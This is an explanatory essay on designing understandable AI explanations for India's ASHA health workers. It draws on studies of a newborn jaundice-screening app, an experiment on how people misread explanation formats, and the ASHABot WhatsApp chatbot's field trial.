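The women were best at rejecting mistakes when the answers carried the health department's name. One said that the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she already knew. The questions came from the government's training course for ASHAs, so the women could check a supposedly official answer against their own training. The workers in Uttar Pradesh could not do this with the jaundice screens because, although they knew what a baby with jaundice looks like, nobody had taught them what a model's explanation should look like when its diagnosis is right.

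## Designing explanations for novice users

The health workers found the explanations confusing but still wanted a real app to include them. Okolo and colleagues report that many of the workers hoped to learn from the explanations and saw such an app as a tutor that could teach them to detect jaundice. One worker, P06, expected to improve her work this way and to share what she learned with her community.

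The workers also wanted something to show families. P04 and P05 already carried paper picture aids that taught pregnant women when to seek urgent care, and said patients trusted them more when they used the aids. P03 thought an explanation would show people how the app had reached its decision and that they needed to see a doctor quickly. P08 expected it to help parents understand why their baby had jaundice and what the symptoms were. But P12 warned that "explaining too much would cause the villagers to worry or panic".

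P09 found both explanations so confusing that she told the team to remove them unless workers could understand them. She said that if an explanation "is easy to understand, then it will have value". The paper's title comes from her answer.

Most of these hopes were about jaundice rather than the model. Even a clear LIME picture would show a mother only which parts of a photo influenced the software, not why her baby was ill or how urgent the illness was. A worker who misread an explanation could also conclude that some parts of a baby have "more" jaundice than others and teach this to families.

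Okolo and colleagues make several design proposals in their discussion that they did not test. The examples below illustrate how each proposal might look in the jaundice app, but the team did not build these screens.

### Naming symptoms

The workers wanted the app to name the symptoms behind its answer. Instead of highlighting regions, the app could show a sentence such as "The arms and legs look yellow but the soles do not, so the jaundice looks moderate." A worker could repeat this to a mother. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) supports the idea indirectly, citing critics who argue that the influence of individual features may not be a clinically meaningful explanation.

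The worker could also check the sentence by looking at the baby's soles. This matters because the more obvious an AI's mistake is, the less often people accept its wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in an exploratory study with 31 new participants, using maze explanations designed to make the AI's errors easy to spot. A health worker would benefit only if she could judge the severity well enough herself, which P06 said she could not do.

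A sentence about symptoms can also be medically sound but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has learned that babies photographed under hospital lights usually have severe jaundice, much as the classifier built by LIME's developers used snow to recognise wolves. If the app's developers add a sentence based on Kramer's rule, the worker sees sound medical reasoning attached to an answer that came from the lighting, which would make a wrong answer more convincing.

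Developers could reduce this risk by building the model in two stages. The first would estimate how yellow each part of the body is, and the second would work out the severity from those estimates alone. The sentence could then report the estimates that the second stage used. The first stage might still mistake the reflection of a yellow blanket for yellow skin, but a worker standing beside the baby might notice the error.

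### Why easy explanations can still mislead

Okolo and colleagues also want to remove decimals, minus signs and statistical terms. In the jaundice app, they would first remove the SHAP number line, which had only confused the workers. They would also remove the model's confidence percentages, but workers still need some way to know when an answer is doubtful, and none of the team's redesigns had conveyed this.

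The paper calls this kind of simplification "only the first step", and the disease-risk experiment by Xuan and colleagues shows why. Its participants, all based in the United Kingdom, saw three other kinds of explanation besides the feature-importance chart. The models were simple enough for the researchers to know exactly how they worked, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused any misunderstanding.

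For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The share who correctly judged the first statement varied widely:

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A chart of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement | 68% |
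| Counterfactual | A sentence describing a change that would have led to a "low risk" prediction | 53% |
| Model architecture | The model's full equation or decision tree | 50% |

People were much worse at recognising what an explanation left out. Even for the counterfactual sentence, which had the best result, only 39% realised they could not judge the second statement. They did worse on the two charts, although they understood these best and rated them easiest. Many people who saw how two measurements affected a prediction concluded that those two mattered most, but the chart did not show how important any measurement was.

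The experiment does not prove that simplifying an explanation makes it more misleading. The four explanations contained different information and came with different statements, some of which may have been harder to judge. Participants were also generally reluctant to answer "cannot infer", choosing it fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was correct four times.

But the results show that P09's condition is not enough to make an explanation safe. Designers of a new jaundice screen would need to test whether workers understand its message and whether they read too much into it, for example by concluding that the parts it does not mention are healthy. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly, but that could be difficult in this app because the health workers skipped most text.

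### Contrasts and uncertainty

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one diagnosis instead of another. The jaundice app might display "Moderate, not severe, because the soles are not yellow." This would make it explicit that normal-looking feet can count as evidence, which P35 missed. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) cites an experiment in which people chose healthier meals more often when an explanation explicitly compared the options than when it gave the same information without the comparison.

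Other results are less encouraging. The counterfactual sentence in Xuan and colleagues' experiment resembles a contrastive explanation, and only about half the participants understood it. The SHAP screen also contrasted three severities, and the health workers misread it. One short sentence may work better than a row of pictures. It should probably go beside the diagnosis at the top of the screen, which was the only text the workers almost always read.

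Okolo and colleagues suggest combining contrasts with an "uncertainty procedure" modelled on what workers do after an inconclusive rapid test. They leave it to future research to find out whether workers repeat the test, rely on the patient's symptoms or refer the patient to a clinic. For a doubtful photo, the jaundice app could withhold the severity and prompt the worker to take another photo in daylight. If the second photo was also unclear, it could prompt her to refer the baby. Unlike "95% confidence", these prompts would give her a next step. But the procedure would start only if the model's confidence was low, and a model can be wrong with high confidence.

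Experimenting with a model can also help workers question it. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes "explorable" explanations, which let ASHAs compare what they expect an AI system to do with what it does. The paper credits this design with reducing overreliance. In the jaundice app, a worker might colour a doll's feet yellow and see whether the answer changes to "severe".

*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports that interactive explanations of image models gave users more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but also created new problems. It recommends choosing the opening view carefully and limiting what the tool can display. Both recommendations would matter for women who had never used a computer, since some might never go beyond the first screen.

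### Language, sound and training

Even simple sentences need the right words, as the double meaning of *bhavishyavaanee*, the Hindi for "predicted", showed. Okolo and colleagues suggest that researchers in different regions build a shared dictionary of AI terms, with simple definitions and translations into local languages. They found that older AI dictionaries covered only Western languages, but point to a newer one in Slovenian and to Wuraola Oyewusi's YouTube videos, which introduce AI in Yoruba, a language widely spoken in Nigeria.

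A dictionary would mainly help developers, since a health worker is unlikely to look up a term during a home visit. The app would need plain wording, such as "This is the app's estimate. A blood test can confirm it."

Okolo and colleagues also call for research into explanations that use text and audio. The jaundice app could read its sentence aloud for workers who skip text or find it hard to read. But during a home visit, the parents would hear it too, before the worker could choose gentler words. That would make P12's worry about panic more serious.

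Many of the workers asked for training. Okolo and colleagues propose scaffolding, which is training and support, such as short tutorials or guided practice, that helps people understand an AI tool and its explanations. This training could build on workers' experience with faulty equipment and puzzling symptoms. In a practice session, a worker might photograph several dolls and learn after each one whether the app was right. The app should be wrong at least once, given the evidence that explanations may help more when people also receive feedback. Sehgal and colleagues warn that a tool could itself produce overreliance if it presents scripted responses as definitive answers instead of as material to reason about.

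Okolo et al. say training should complement better design, not replace it. India has nearly a million ASHAs, so a screen they could understand only after long training would be expensive to introduce.

The last proposal, which the fieldwork supports, is to involve health workers throughout development. Staff of the partner organisation spotted the problem with red before the interviews, but only the health workers revealed the problems with yellow. Designers of earlier tools for such workers seldom considered their perspective, and the tools often gave them more tasks, according to the George Institute's *AI designs Community health workers* (2025). A companion post, the George Institute's *Large AI model community health workers* (2025), describes a chatbot project in which programmers did not fully understand what an ASHA does and field staff did not understand the programming terms. One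 programmer made a presentation to explain the terms. Developers may also need persuading that explanations are worth the effort, since many of the 12 AI practitioners Okolo and Lin interviewed for a 2024 paper did not use XAI.

### A chatbot with experts behind it

ASHABot put several of these ideas into practice, although it did not diagnose illness from photos. Ramjee and colleagues, who included Vashistha, built it with Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation in Rajasthan. ASHAs sent it questions on WhatsApp by text or voice, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote answers from documents that doctors had approved. If the documents did not contain an answer, the chatbot replied that it could not answer and passed the question to auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training. Once at least three of them agreed, it sent their answer to the ASHA.

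An explanation for a chatbot's answer should show a worker whether the system understood her question and whether the answer came from a reliable source, instead of highlighting regions. Misunderstandings were common enough to matter. The software once mistook *saans* (breath) for *saas* (mother-in-law) in a question about a baby's breathing, and in a pilot it translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's ordinary meaning in Hindi.

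When ASHABot could not answer a spoken question, it showed the worker its transcript of her question. A novice could check this explanation because she knew what she had said. Some women trusted the chatbot less after seeing its mistakes. One of them, ASHA6, preferred to ask her nurse-midwife which vaccine to give because she feared the chatbot would mishear her. But the transcript appeared only when the chatbot had no answer, so a worker got no warning when it answered a question it had misheard.

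Ramjee and colleagues tested the system with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days in 2024. It replied "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives reached a consensus on only 19 of those. Those answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere. The nurse-midwives received no pay for the extra work, and some feared that colleagues would judge them for not knowing an answer. A jaundice app that sent doubtful photos to experts could face the same delays, and a sick newborn might need treatment sooner.

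The interviews also partly answer Okolo and colleagues' question about how workers handle uncertainty. For critical questions, the ASHAs consulted handbooks, the internet, nurse-midwives or doctors. ASHA16, for example, asked a more senior health worker about infants who had accidentally received too much iron syrup. When the ASHAs knew part of the answer, they acted on it and often asked the chatbot again later. If they were only curious, they usually dropped the question.

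Training did not solve the problem of trust. In sessions of about 15 minutes, a field worker warned the ASHAs that the chatbot could be wrong and told them to consult their nurse-midwives when unsure. Many first tested it with questions they could already answer, then checked it less as it kept getting these right. Its replies that it did not know an answer also raised their trust, as did its stated partnership with the state health ministry. In the later study of chatbot framings, however, an official label helped ASHAs reject wrong advice.

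Ramjee and colleagues conclude that some ASHAs overrelied on the chatbot despite the training. They could not measure how often, because they did not plant wrong answers. Before the launch, two doctors had given samples of its answers average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, yet only one of the 18 ASHAs the researchers interviewed reported any answers that conflicted with what she believed. She described two such answers. Both were correct, but she kept her own mistaken beliefs, and in one case her nurse-midwife had supported her. So teaching workers to doubt AI is not enough if the people they consult are also wrong.

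A chatbot can also help with the conversation that P12 worried about. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* reports that when Mani Devi, an ASHA, asked about an underweight baby, the chatbot gave her a normal weight, feeding advice and guidance on counselling the mother without alarming her. This is one success story from a company whose researchers helped build the tool, but the idea would suit the jaundice app. The worker could see that the baby's soles look yellow and that the app has flagged possible severe jaundice, along with a calmer sentence for the parents, "Your baby needs to see a doctor today."
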